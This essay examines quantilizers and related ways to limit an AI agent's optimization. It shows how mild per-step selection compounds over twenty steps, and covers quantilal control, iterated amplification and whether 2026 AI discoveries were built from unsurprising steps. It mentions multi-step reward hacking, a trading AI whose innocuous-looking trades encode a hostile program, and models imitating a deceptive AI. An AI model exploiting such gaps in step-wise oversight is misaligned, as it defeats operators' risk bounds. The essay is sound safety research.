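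*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes the same point with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly can expect to need fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can expect to need only five hundred. Simon also imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch part by part, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. The other builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, so an interruption undoes only a few minutes' work. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch.

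The saving shrinks quickly if the checks are further apart.

| When the agent can check its work | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| After every step | 640 |
| After every 2 steps | about 10,000 |
| After every 5 steps | about 130 million |
| After every 10 steps | about 2 quadrillion |
| Only at the end | about 10³⁰ |

### Ordinary steps and an extraordinary sequence

If a quantilizer takes the twenty steps with q = 1/32 at each, and the right option always scores best, it takes that option every time and completes the task. At each step, it does only what a trusted person would do at least one time in 32.

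But the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so the density ratios multiply too. If each step can become 32 times as likely, the whole 20-step sequence can become 32²⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, times as likely. For an arbitrary hidden cost, the bound on expected harm grows by the same factor, so it is no better than the bound for an agent that chooses among complete plans with q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Splitting the task reduces the number of tries to 640, but the agent still applies 100 bits of optimization.

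Losing the guarantee can matter in practice. Suppose each of a hospital's twenty departments must close for maintenance on one of the next 32 nights. Left alone, each department picks a night at random. One closed department does no harm, but the hospital cannot treat emergencies if all twenty close together. An agent picks the nights one department at a time, with q = 1/32, and scores each night by how cheaply it can hire a repair crew. One night is the cheapest, so the agent closes all twenty departments on it, without aiming to shut the hospital, by applying the same small preference twenty times. If the departments had chosen for themselves, the probability of all twenty picking that night would have been 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

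Operators who want to keep the general guarantee have to apply one limit on optimization to all the steps combined. If that limit is ten bits, each of the twenty steps gets half a bit, which means keeping the best 71% of options. The chance of completing the task then rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to at most 2⁻⁹⁰.

The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ assumes that trusted people get only one try at each step. If they would check their work and try again, they would complete the task within 640 tries a little over half the time. A quantilizer that selects among such working histories needs only about one bit of optimization. In that case the reply succeeds, because the task was never very improbable for people working in the usual way. The catastrophe probability c then has to cover everything those people do in 640 tries, including the failures.

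### When the bounds add instead of multiplying

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor illustrated the problem with two separate games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as a score. Under the base distribution, every number is equally likely.

A quantilizer that plays each game separately with q = 1/8 always names numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such pairs 1/64 of the time, so if all the hidden harm lies there, the expected harm is 64 times the base level. A quantilizer that picks both numbers together, also with q = 1/8, chooses at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its expected harm is at most 8 times the base level, but its average score is about 1.67 instead of 1.875.

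Playing the games separately becomes acceptable if their costs are independent. Taylor assumes that the total hidden cost is a sum of terms, each depending on the action in only one game. Each term, and therefore the sum, can then grow by at most a factor of 1/q.

The assumption greatly lowers the bound on risk for the twenty-step task. Suppose a trusted person's action at each step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. The quantilizer's risk is then at most 32 in a million per step and at most 640 in a million over the twenty steps, which is within a tolerance of one in a thousand. Without the assumption, the bound is 20 in a million multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰, which is far above 1 and so doesn't limit the risk.

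The harms from different steps are nearly independent when a mistake affects only the step where it occurs. For example, if a program runs in isolation and crashes, the project's other programs are unaffected. The independence assumption fails for the hospital closures, where no single choice is harmful.

Taylor gave a more extreme example. A trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and trusted behaviour is to do either with equal probability. Another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1, and after a million choices it runs the record as a program. If the trades encode a hostile superintelligence, the result is disastrous, even though each trade was at most twice as likely as usual. Quantilizing each trade separately would not produce that sequence, and Taylor's intuition was that doing so is usually not dangerous. But the example shows how badly the assumption of independent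 costs can fail, and Taylor did not say what weaker assumption would be enough.

One could limit how many steps can combine to cause harm. If every harm depends on at most k steps, and people's choices at different steps are independent, quantilizing each step separately multiplies the expected harm by at most 32ᵏ.

| Steps that can combine to cause harm (k) | Largest increase in expected harm | Base risk that fits a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 |
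|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | about 1,000 times | 1 in a million |
| 3 | about 33,000 times | 1 in 33 million |
| 5 | about 34 million times | 1 in 34 billion |
| 20 | 2¹⁰⁰ times | about 1 in 10³³ |

So operators could tolerate harmful pairs of steps, and perhaps harmful triples, but not much more. Simon's argument that many complex systems are nearly decomposable gives some reason to hope that k is often small. In such systems, components interact strongly within each part but only weakly across parts. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, but the weak interactions accumulate over time, as when rooms separated by good but imperfect insulation slowly reach the same temperature. Independence is therefore easier to defend for a week-long project than for a ten-year one.

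### Choosing each step in light of the others

The same difficulty came up in an online discussion of the rule that sets q from the score's error. A reader objected that a policy made of individually likely actions may be unlikely as a whole. The rule's author had suggested limiting the whole plan and then drawing its steps one at a time, each conditional on the steps already chosen.

Taylor's two games show how this works. The joint quantilizer selects pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It can do this by drawing the first number x with density 8(x − ½), for x between 0.5 and 1, and then drawing the second number uniformly between 1.5 − x and 1. If the first number is 0.6, its density is 0.8 times the usual, and the second number must be at least 0.9, so its density is 10 times the usual. If the first number is 0.95, the two factors are 3.6 and about 2.2. The factors always multiply to 8,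 so the agent can select strongly at one step only if it selects weakly at the other, and the guarantee holds however the costs interact.

This solves the problem the reader raised, but the twenty-step task still exceeds the limit. The limit applies to the complete plan, which still needs 100 bits.

Dividing a plan into steps exactly is also hard, because to draw the first step correctly, the agent must know how likely each option is to lead to a good finished plan. In the twenty-step task, the right first step raises that probability from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁵, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. The reader doubted that such exact divisions would be common. The rule's author expected approximate ones to be easy to find and suggested correcting them by rejection sampling, discarding some of the draws so that the rest have the right distribution. But it remained unproven that an approximation would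 preserve q.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows how many queries it can take to draw such a plan. Its example task is to generate a string of D binary digits that contains an even number of ones. Without a "process verifier", which checks unfinished outputs, any method needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average, because a query gives no information unless it exactly matches one hidden string. For 101 digits, that is 2¹⁰⁰ queries. Real language models are unlikely to be this uninformative, but they often behave unpredictably on improbable text, which a long output is more likely to contain.

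### Quantilal control

In most projects, earlier choices also change the situation in which later ones are made. Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* extends quantilizers to this case, using a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Trusted people follow a reference policy. Every state has a reward that the agent knows and a penalty that it doesn't. The penalty is never negative and averages at most 1 over the states that the reference policy visits.

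The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case for reward minus η times penalty, where η is a number that sets the weight of the penalty. In the worst case, all the penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. The agent therefore maximizes

average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states s),

where Z(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and Z₀(s) is the same share for the reference policy.

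This ratio compares visits to states, not whole sequences of actions, so it needn't multiply at every step. The agent can take many unusual actions as long as they keep leading to states that trusted people often visit. It needs no memory beyond the current state, but unlike an ordinary optimal agent, it may have to choose at random. Kosoy's original polynomial-time algorithm only approximates the best policy, but *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that the exact policy can also be found in polynomial time.

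But quantilal control gives little help with the twenty-step task. Suppose the state records how many steps are complete. Trusted people who get one try at each step reach the last state once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so an agent that reaches it reliably has a ratio of about 2¹⁰⁰ there, meaning it is about 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as they are to reach that state. The large ratio reflects a lack of knowledge, since hardly any trusted person has been in that state and nobody knows what can go wrong in it. Covering harmful combinations would also require the state to record the earlier choices, which for the hospital's closures means about 2¹⁰⁰ possible records.

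Operators could instead study how trusted people act in each new situation, for example by giving someone the results of the first fourteen steps and observing how safely that person handles the fifteenth. Suppose that in every situation the agent reaches, a trusted person's next step would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a catastrophe. Then twenty steps at q = 1/32 again carry a total risk of at most 640 in a million. This holds even if individually harmless steps can combine into a catastrophe, because the people at each step can see what came before. A department head who saw that nineteen other departments were closing on a certain night would almost never choose the same night. The safety of this approach therefore depends on whether people would recognize a dangerous combination while they could still prevent it.

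### Dividing the thinking itself

A research programme led by Paul Christiano tries to build a more capable system from many small pieces of human thinking, rather than by selecting among whole human actions. The hypothesis that people can divide hard problems this way is called *factored cognition*.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to predict the combined answer directly, so in the next round the person has slightly better assistants and can handle slightly harder questions. In the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, developers repeatedly train a model to imitate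 a person who has access to that model. If all goes well, the AI ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person. With ten subquestions per question, six levels of division produce a million small questions.

Amplification improves the base distribution instead of lowering q. It has no outside score for the AI to exploit, because the goal is implicit in how the person combines the answers. But small risks again add up across the pieces. If each of a million pieces independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Combinations may also be harder to notice than in the hospital, because a person can divide a question without seeing all the material it concerns.

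Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Models trained with it learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers, and needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, compared with tens of millions of solved examples for ordinary training. However, a hand-written program divided the questions, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments give no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

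The main objection is that some insights may be impossible to reach by splitting a task into steps. Someone who knows two fields may notice the same structure in both, but nobody would ask a subquestion about the connection unless they already suspected it. Christiano and colleagues believe that complex real tasks can generally be divided, but they accept that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Their method doesn't require the AI to keep dividing problems after training, so it can learn its own way of handling them whole. That might recover the lost efficiency, but the AI would no longer be following steps that people took. And if no division leads to an insight, the training answers won't contain it.

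How much this matters depends on how many steps have to be solved together. If two of the twenty steps depend on a single insight, the agent needs about a thousand tries to find it, instead of the 64 it would need to solve the two steps separately. If ten steps depend on it, the agent needs about a quadrillion tries.

### What a check has to detect

When a dial clicks in Simon's safe, the burglar knows that it is set correctly and never has to be touched again. Most checks provide less information. A computer can confirm that a line of a proof follows from the lines before it, but a valid line may not help prove the theorem. The agent also needs to know whether a step has brought it closer to the goal.

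Simon described proving a theorem as a search through a maze, guided by signs of progress. He traced all such guidance to feedback from earlier attempts and to experience with similar problems. For a task unlike anything people have done, there is little such experience to draw on.

An imperfect check can still be very useful. Suppose it passes every correct step but also some wrong ones, and the agent can test the finished result and start again if that result fails.

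| Wrong steps that pass the check | Chance that all twenty accepted steps are right | Tries needed for a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 640 |
| 0.1% | 54% | about 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 110,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1.8 trillion | about 280 trillion |

These figures depend on the check's errors being random. If some kinds of wrong step reliably look like progress, an agent that picks the best-looking option will find them much more often, and it may repeat the mistake when it starts again.

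The figures also hold only if failed tries are harmless. About 620 of the 640 tries fail. If the agent carries out each failed try in the world, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 6%. The method is therefore much better suited to mathematics, or to designs that people can test in isolation, than to a pivotal act.

An overseer could also judge each step before the agent takes it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which AI agents optimized only their next step, guided by an overseer's approval. This avoided multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up a trick at one step to raise its reward at a later one. The method removes the incentive to assemble a harmful combination deliberately, but an overseer would still need to look at all twenty of the hospital's closures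 together. The paper presents quantilizers as less promising because they restrict an agent's abilities across the board and so reduce performance too much. Approving single steps can also reduce performance, since a naive version might leave an agent unable to make long-term plans.

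## Whether actual discoveries were made of unsurprising steps

An agent can reach a breakthrough through mild selection at each step only if trusted people were fairly likely to take each of those steps. The history of science gives mixed evidence on how often that holds. People have often made the same discovery independently, which suggests that it was within ordinary reach. But highly cited papers tend to contain combinations of ideas that few others had tried. The AI results of 2025 and 2026 are easier to examine, because researchers can break a new proof into its steps and sometimes rerun part of the search that led to it.

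### Discoveries made more than once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton drew on 264 cases. He suspected that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had several if the first publication hadn't led others to drop the same work.

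Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, later compared Merton's cases with a simple model in which a thousand people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. Several people reach for some apples, and nobody reaches for others.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

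The model fits well for discoveries with up to four discoverers. In the model, researchers make 63% of the available discoveries, so a typical discovery needs less than one bit of optimization relative to the whole field.

However, improbable discoveries would hardly ever appear on a list of multiple discoveries. Suppose there are also a million possible discoveries, and the field has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each. It would make about 1,000 of them, but the expected number with two discoverers would be only 0.5. Merton's list would look the same, even though most of the discoveries made were very unlikely.

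The example also shows that a field can be almost certain to make some improbable discoveries even though each particular one is unlikely. That helps people who would welcome any major advance, but not someone who needs a specific one, such as a pivotal act.

A common objection is that people credited with the same discovery on such lists may have found different things. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that this was true of the dozen or so people credited with the conservation of energy, whose findings only later looked like one law.

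Two recent cases show how much this matters here. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any computer must take to solve a basic logic problem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) gives the same time bound for both companies' algorithms, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) places OpenAI's outside the class of methods that contains Anthropic's. The next month, both companies proved on the same day that VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives different bounds for the two proofs, so their arguments probably differed too.

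A historian of ideas may count these as separate discoveries, but the probability of success includes all of them, because any route to the theorem counts as success. Kuhn's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a particular idea was inevitable than against the claim that a result was achievable.

It is less clear that the discoveries were independent. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day after OpenAI's announcement. That left little time to find a different algorithm and have a computer check the proof, so Anthropic's model probably didn't start from OpenAI's result. But the two companies' models learned from much of the same literature, so their agreement is better evidence about what strong AI systems could do in 2026 than about what human researchers were likely to do.

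### Ordinary work with an unusual combination

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues measured how unusual 17.9 million papers were by the pairs of journals cited together in their reference lists. They compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. They gave each paper two measures, one for its typical pair and one for the most unusual tenth of its pairs.

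Papers did best when their typical pair was very conventional but their most unusual tenth of pairs included some rare ones. About 9% of such papers were among the 5% most cited, nearly twice the normal rate. This fits the idea that most steps in a discovery are ordinary and a few are unusual.

The effect is modest, though. Only about 9% of papers with this profile were hits, and raising the chance of a hit from 5% to 9% takes less than one bit of selection. A pair of journals is also only a rough stand-in for an idea.

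Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) used a measure closer to a base distribution. They trained a model on tens of millions of papers and patents to predict which keywords and which cited journals would appear together. Work to which the model gave a low probability was more likely to be among the 10% most cited. These surprising results came most often from researchers who brought methods from one field to an audience in a distant one.

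That last finding somewhat weakens the case for rare steps. If a biologist would almost never think of a method that every physicist knows, the method is a rare step under a base distribution of biologists but an easy one under a mixed group that includes physicists looking at the biologist's problem. The rare event may be someone with the relevant knowledge encountering the problem.

Neither study can settle how probable breakthroughs are. Citations measure attention, and the data leave out unusual projects that failed before publication. If most surprising combinations fail before publication, someone who tries one may have a poor chance of success even though the published ones do well.

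### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds discoveries out of many small changes. It works in a loop:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and provides code that scores any version automatically.
2. The system takes an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good versions.
3. A language model proposes edits.
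4. The system runs the edited program and scores it.
5. Promising versions go into the database, where they can become the starting point for later edits.

The language model only has to propose changes that look reasonable given the current program. Scoring determines which changes are kept, so improvements accumulate even if no single answer from the model would contain them all.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The developers reported that the successful program came from fifteen rounds of edits. On a set of more than fifty mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

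If each of the fifteen rounds had needed 200 proposals, every round would have used about 7.6 bits of selection, and the whole search would have taken only 3,000 proposals. But the finished program would be about 115 bits away from what the model would write by editing repeatedly without selection. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that plausible edits can add up to a new result, but it doesn't limit the total density ratio.

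Some of the steps were also of a kind that people don't take. The edits improved a program that searches for multiplication methods by numerical optimization, and that program then found the method with 48 multiplications. A programmer could plausibly have written any one of the edits, but nobody would have worked out the numbers in that method by hand.

### A new algorithm from old parts

In October 2026, an algorithm discovered by the AI model Claude overturned two long-standing beliefs about computation. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Many researchers believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams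 (2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplifies and extends Claude's algorithm.

Their account makes it possible to list where the main parts came from:

1. Strassen's method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it to blocks within blocks makes the saving grow.
2. Arnold Schönhage found an identity that computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications.
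3. Don Coppersmith applied this identity repeatedly, in a 1982 paper, to multiply a long thin matrix by a short wide one.
4. The new algorithm runs a version of Coppersmith's method but skips every branch that contributes only to entries nobody needs.
5. Earlier researchers had already shown how to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into the problem of computing selected entries of such a product.

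Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe only the fourth part as the main new idea. Researchers had developed the fifth part mostly as evidence that the selected-entries problem was hard. Once someone found a fast algorithm for that problem, the same results gave fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

Skipping unneeded work is an ordinary thing for a programmer to try, but it was not obvious that it would help here. Each entry of the product depends on many branches of the calculation, so even a small selection of entries might have needed nearly all of them. The proof shows that every entry has one final branch of its own but shares its others with many entries. If the matrices have N rows and D columns, a selection of N²/√D entries needs only about N²/D^(1/18) final branches. Most other fast multiplication methods lack the structure that makes this work, and Alman and Vassilevska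 Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities without success.

Vassilevska Williams then tested how close people had been. A PhD student's notes from 2023 described the approach and several failed attempts to make it work. She gave these notes to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and a paper with some related conjectures that the approach might refute. Fable 5.1 found a refutation in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. In a second prompt, she asked them to extend the method to the problem behind 3SUM and shortest paths, and both succeeded within about 45 minutes. Without the student's notes, the models tried to refute the related conjectures three times each and failed every time.

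This suggests that the final steps were quite likely for someone who already had the approach, but the sample is small. Both runs with the notes succeeded, and all six without them failed. If the notes had made no difference, the chance that the two successes would be exactly those two runs is 1 in 28. Six failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 39% per attempt without the notes, so the notes could have been worth anything from one or two bits to a great many.

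More importantly, Vassilevska Williams wrote the prompts after seeing the answer. The prompts paired the notes with the one paper that contained the right identity, and pointed to the version of the problem in which the method works. If a researcher in 2023 would have found a hundred papers equally promising, picking that one would have taken another 6.6 bits. That is still a small number, and someone patient could have searched all hundred, but nobody did, and the notes went unused for more than three years.

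### The exponential time hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

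The refutations solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant were 1, the exponent would still be half of n when n is 2²⁵⁶.

According to Majdoddin, Anthropic's algorithm first turns 3-SAT into a sum over a network in which every node is connected to every other. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each node has a table of numbers indexed by the strings on its connections. The algorithm has to multiply the matching table entries and add up the results over all possible strings. It rewrites part of this calculation as sums and differences of simpler networks, and works through each in whatever order takes the least computation. Then it merges groups of nodes and applies the same procedure to the smaller network.

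Each level of this procedure squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent, measured per bit on the connections, by about 1/√2. In an idealized version that starts from two nodes, L levels let the algorithm handle K = 2^(2^L) nodes and multiply the exponent by 2^(−L/2), which equals 1/√(log₂ K).

| Levels | Nodes | Exponent per bit, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
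| 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.03 |

Much of the proof's power therefore comes from repeating a procedure, which would surprise no specialist who already had one worth repeating. Finding that procedure may have been much harder. Majdoddin shows that the procedure has no advantage over one standard method on networks of three nodes or fewer. At four nodes it does better than two standard families of methods, if recent results on matrix multiplication hold. A researcher who tried the idea on the smallest cases would have had little reason to continue.

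Running the algorithm would not have helped either. Majdoddin estimates that, for problems with as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's original algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones only beyond about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. A series of improvements lowers this to about 2⁴²⁰, still far more than the atoms in the observable universe. A system like AlphaEvolve that scored programs by their speed would have rejected every version. The only sign of progress was a mathematical argument about growth rates, and someone had to know that it was worth making.

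The result was also much more surprising than disruptive, which shows that an improbable discovery need not be transformative. Hundreds of published results assumed the hypothesis, but Brunner and colleagues show that many of them still hold, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

### Easy to follow, hard to find

Other researchers quickly found simpler proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem.

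The short proofs are evidence that the result has a simple explanation, but they don't show that it was easy to find. These researchers knew that the hypothesis was false, and they had a working refutation to study. Before October 2026, anyone looking for a fast algorithm had to consider that there might be none.

Checking a proof doesn't require knowing how anyone could have thought of it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on an early manuscript of the switching lemma, a famous result. He believed he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood it properly only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

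Written records from before a discovery are a better guide than memory to what people believed at the time. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an unpublished note that one of the blog's authors wrote about two years earlier. In it, the author describes the 3SUM conjecture as widely believed and personally thinks that no substantially faster algorithm exists. The first reason given is that many people had tried to find one.

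Beliefs like this affect the base distribution. If most specialists think a problem has no solution, few will work on it, and the least likely step may be the decision to look. Some discoveries would then be improbable under the distribution of what specialists usually do, but fairly likely under the distribution of what they would do if asked to spend a year trying. When a company assigns an AI thousands of open problems, the AI takes the step of looking every time. Operators could therefore use the second distribution without any extra selection, provided they know which problems to assign.

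The published successes are also a biased sample. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that this was under 10% of the problems the AI received, so it must have received more than 3,700. The solved problems are probably those with solutions closest to what the model already tended to produce. Even if all 372 solutions used only familiar techniques, the other problems might need something else.

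In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that settling whether P equals NP will require new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits to a poor record on such questions. In 2022 he thought AI was far from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and he hadn't imagined that it would be finding proofs within five years.

### Adding up the surprise

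A more direct test would measure how improbable each step of a theorem's proof is under a language model that was not trained on that proof. For each step, researchers would give the model the theorem and the preceding steps, sample many continuations, and count how many contain the next idea. If a fraction p of them do, that step contributes log₂(1/p) bits, and the sum over all steps is the total for the proof.

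The total would be an upper limit on the selection needed to prove the theorem, because the model might also find other proofs. How the bits are spread across the steps would matter too. Twenty steps with a probability of one half each add up to 20 bits, and so do nineteen certain steps and one with a probability of about one in a million. An agent that can check each step would find the first proof in about forty tries but would need about a million for the second.

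Researchers would have to count ideas rather than lines of text. In the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, arbitrary choices of notation could easily add up to 17,000 bits, and one extraordinary idea worth 30 bits would be undetectable in that total. The proof's length and the fact that a computer can verify every line therefore give almost no information about whether it contains such an idea.

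Several other choices could distort the result:

- The model's training data must end before the proof appeared. Models trained after October 2026 may simply remember the refutations.
- A published proof is rarely in the order of its discovery. It may open with a strange definition whose purpose becomes clear twenty pages later, and the model would find that definition very surprising even if the discoverer reached it by a natural route.
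- Showing the model the earlier steps tells it that they lead somewhere. A researcher who had taken the same steps would not know that, and might well have turned back.
- A weak model will find routine expert steps surprising, while a very strong one may find nothing surprising that people would. Only a model that predicts trusted specialists well can measure surprise relative to them.

The third problem would make discoveries look easier than they were, and the second would usually make them look harder. Researchers could estimate the effect of the third problem by mixing in dead ends, so that the model has to judge whether to continue. They could also test the method on old theorems whose discoverers' notebooks survive, though the model would have to be trained only on texts written before the discovery.

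No one appears to have published this test for any of the 2026 results. Vassilevska Williams's experiment comes closest. It measured how often a model could take the next step with and without a particular idea. A proper version would use many runs and have the model choose among a hundred papers instead of giving it the right one. Each attempt takes less than an hour, so the test would need little time.

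Repeating such a test outside mathematics would be much harder, because someone has to determine whether an alternative step would also have worked. A proof checker can often do that in minutes. A chemist may have to run an experiment for each alternative, and in medicine a single answer can require a trial that lasts years. In politics there is usually no way to find out. Historians can ask whether another negotiator would have proposed the same treaty, but they can't test whether the other parties would have accepted a different one.

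## Conditioning a generative model to make excellent outputs likelier

An operator who wants an excellent answer from a language model can draw a million ordinary answers and keep the best, or describe an excellent answer in the prompt and draw once. The second method, called conditioning, restricts a generative model to outputs that fit a description, such as the work of an outstanding scientist. Developers can also train a model on outputs labelled by quality and then ask it for outputs with the top label. Descriptions and quality labels both give the operator a better distribution to draw from, so they seem to reduce the selection needed afterwards.

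### Paying for rarity once

Suppose the hospital trains a model on its managers' plans, each labelled with its score, and asks for a plan that scores at least 25. If the model has learned the base distribution D correctly, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each plan a that meets the condition:

P(a | score ≥ 25) = D(a) / P(score ≥ 25).

Plans 8 to 12 meet the condition. Their base probabilities add up to 10%, so conditioning makes each one ten times as likely. The probability of reorganizing the department rises from 3% to 30%, and the probability of logging patients late rises from 0.1% to 1%. These are exactly the 0.1-quantilizer's probabilities, so the average hidden harm is also 6 minutes.

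Decision transformers, for example, learn from records of play that include the score, and the operator then asks for play with a high score. According to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, asking for one fixed score resembles satisficing, while asking for a score in the top 5% of past results is quantilizing. A more aggressive option weights each outcome by an exponential of its score, which gives the best policy under a KL penalty.

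*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) explains that even the exponential version is a kind of filter. If no output scores above r_max, the operator can accept each draw with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r is its score and α sets how gentle the filter is. The accepted draws follow the KL-penalized policy exactly. Filtering multiplies any output's probability by at most 1 divided by the overall acceptance rate, so a filter that accepts one draw in a million has a density ratio of at most a million.

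A description in words has a similar cap. If x is the description, then

P(a | x) / P(a) = P(x | a) / P(x) ≤ 1 / P(x).

RyanCarey (2021) argued in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a prompted language model acts like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt, and that the guarantee is very weak because this probability is usually tiny.

Conditioning saves computation. Suppose a result has a base probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, and every text containing it matches a description that only one text in 2²⁵ matches. Once the model has learned to follow the description, the operator needs about 2¹⁵ draws, or 33,000, instead of a trillion. But the 25 bits of conditioning and 15 bits of selection add up to 40, so together they still make the result about 2⁴⁰ times as likely as it was in a single draw from the base model.

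The cap matters only if the operator has no better information about harm. Perhaps one human text in ten million is a recipe for lemon cake. The general bound then allows such recipes to be ten million times as harmful as the average text, but anyone can read a few thousand of them and see that they aren't. An operator who can judge the conditioned distribution directly may treat it as a new base distribution, with its own success probability p and catastrophe probability c. Bayes' rule also shows when this helps:

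new p/c = old p/c × P(x | success) / P(x | catastrophe).

Conditioning on a description raises the ratio of successes to catastrophes only if the description fits successes better than it fits catastrophes. "A specialist writing a proof" works well when the goal is to prove a theorem, because it fits almost no catastrophes. "An extremely capable person" may work badly, since great ability also helps people cause great harm.

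### What a prompt adds

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn builds the base distribution by conditioning a generative model. The prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task and asks for that person's plan. This can still go wrong, because people who only believe they are good also fit the description.

A single draw gives the operator the plan of a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt brings out the best human work, but it also raises the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose valuable invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Jermyn regards this as the ordinary danger of giving people more power, which isn't specific to AI.

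Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes excellent outputs even likelier. The model may then imitate a more capable biologist than any likely to exist, or a real one on the best day of their life. It may also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

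That conclusion is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't always follow. Suppose half of all successful plans come from extremely capable people. If half of all catastrophic plans do too, conditioning on such people leaves p/c unchanged and only reduces the number of draws needed. If only 5% of catastrophic plans do, the ratio improves tenfold. Jermyn gives reasons to expect power and danger to rise together but doesn't estimate how closely.

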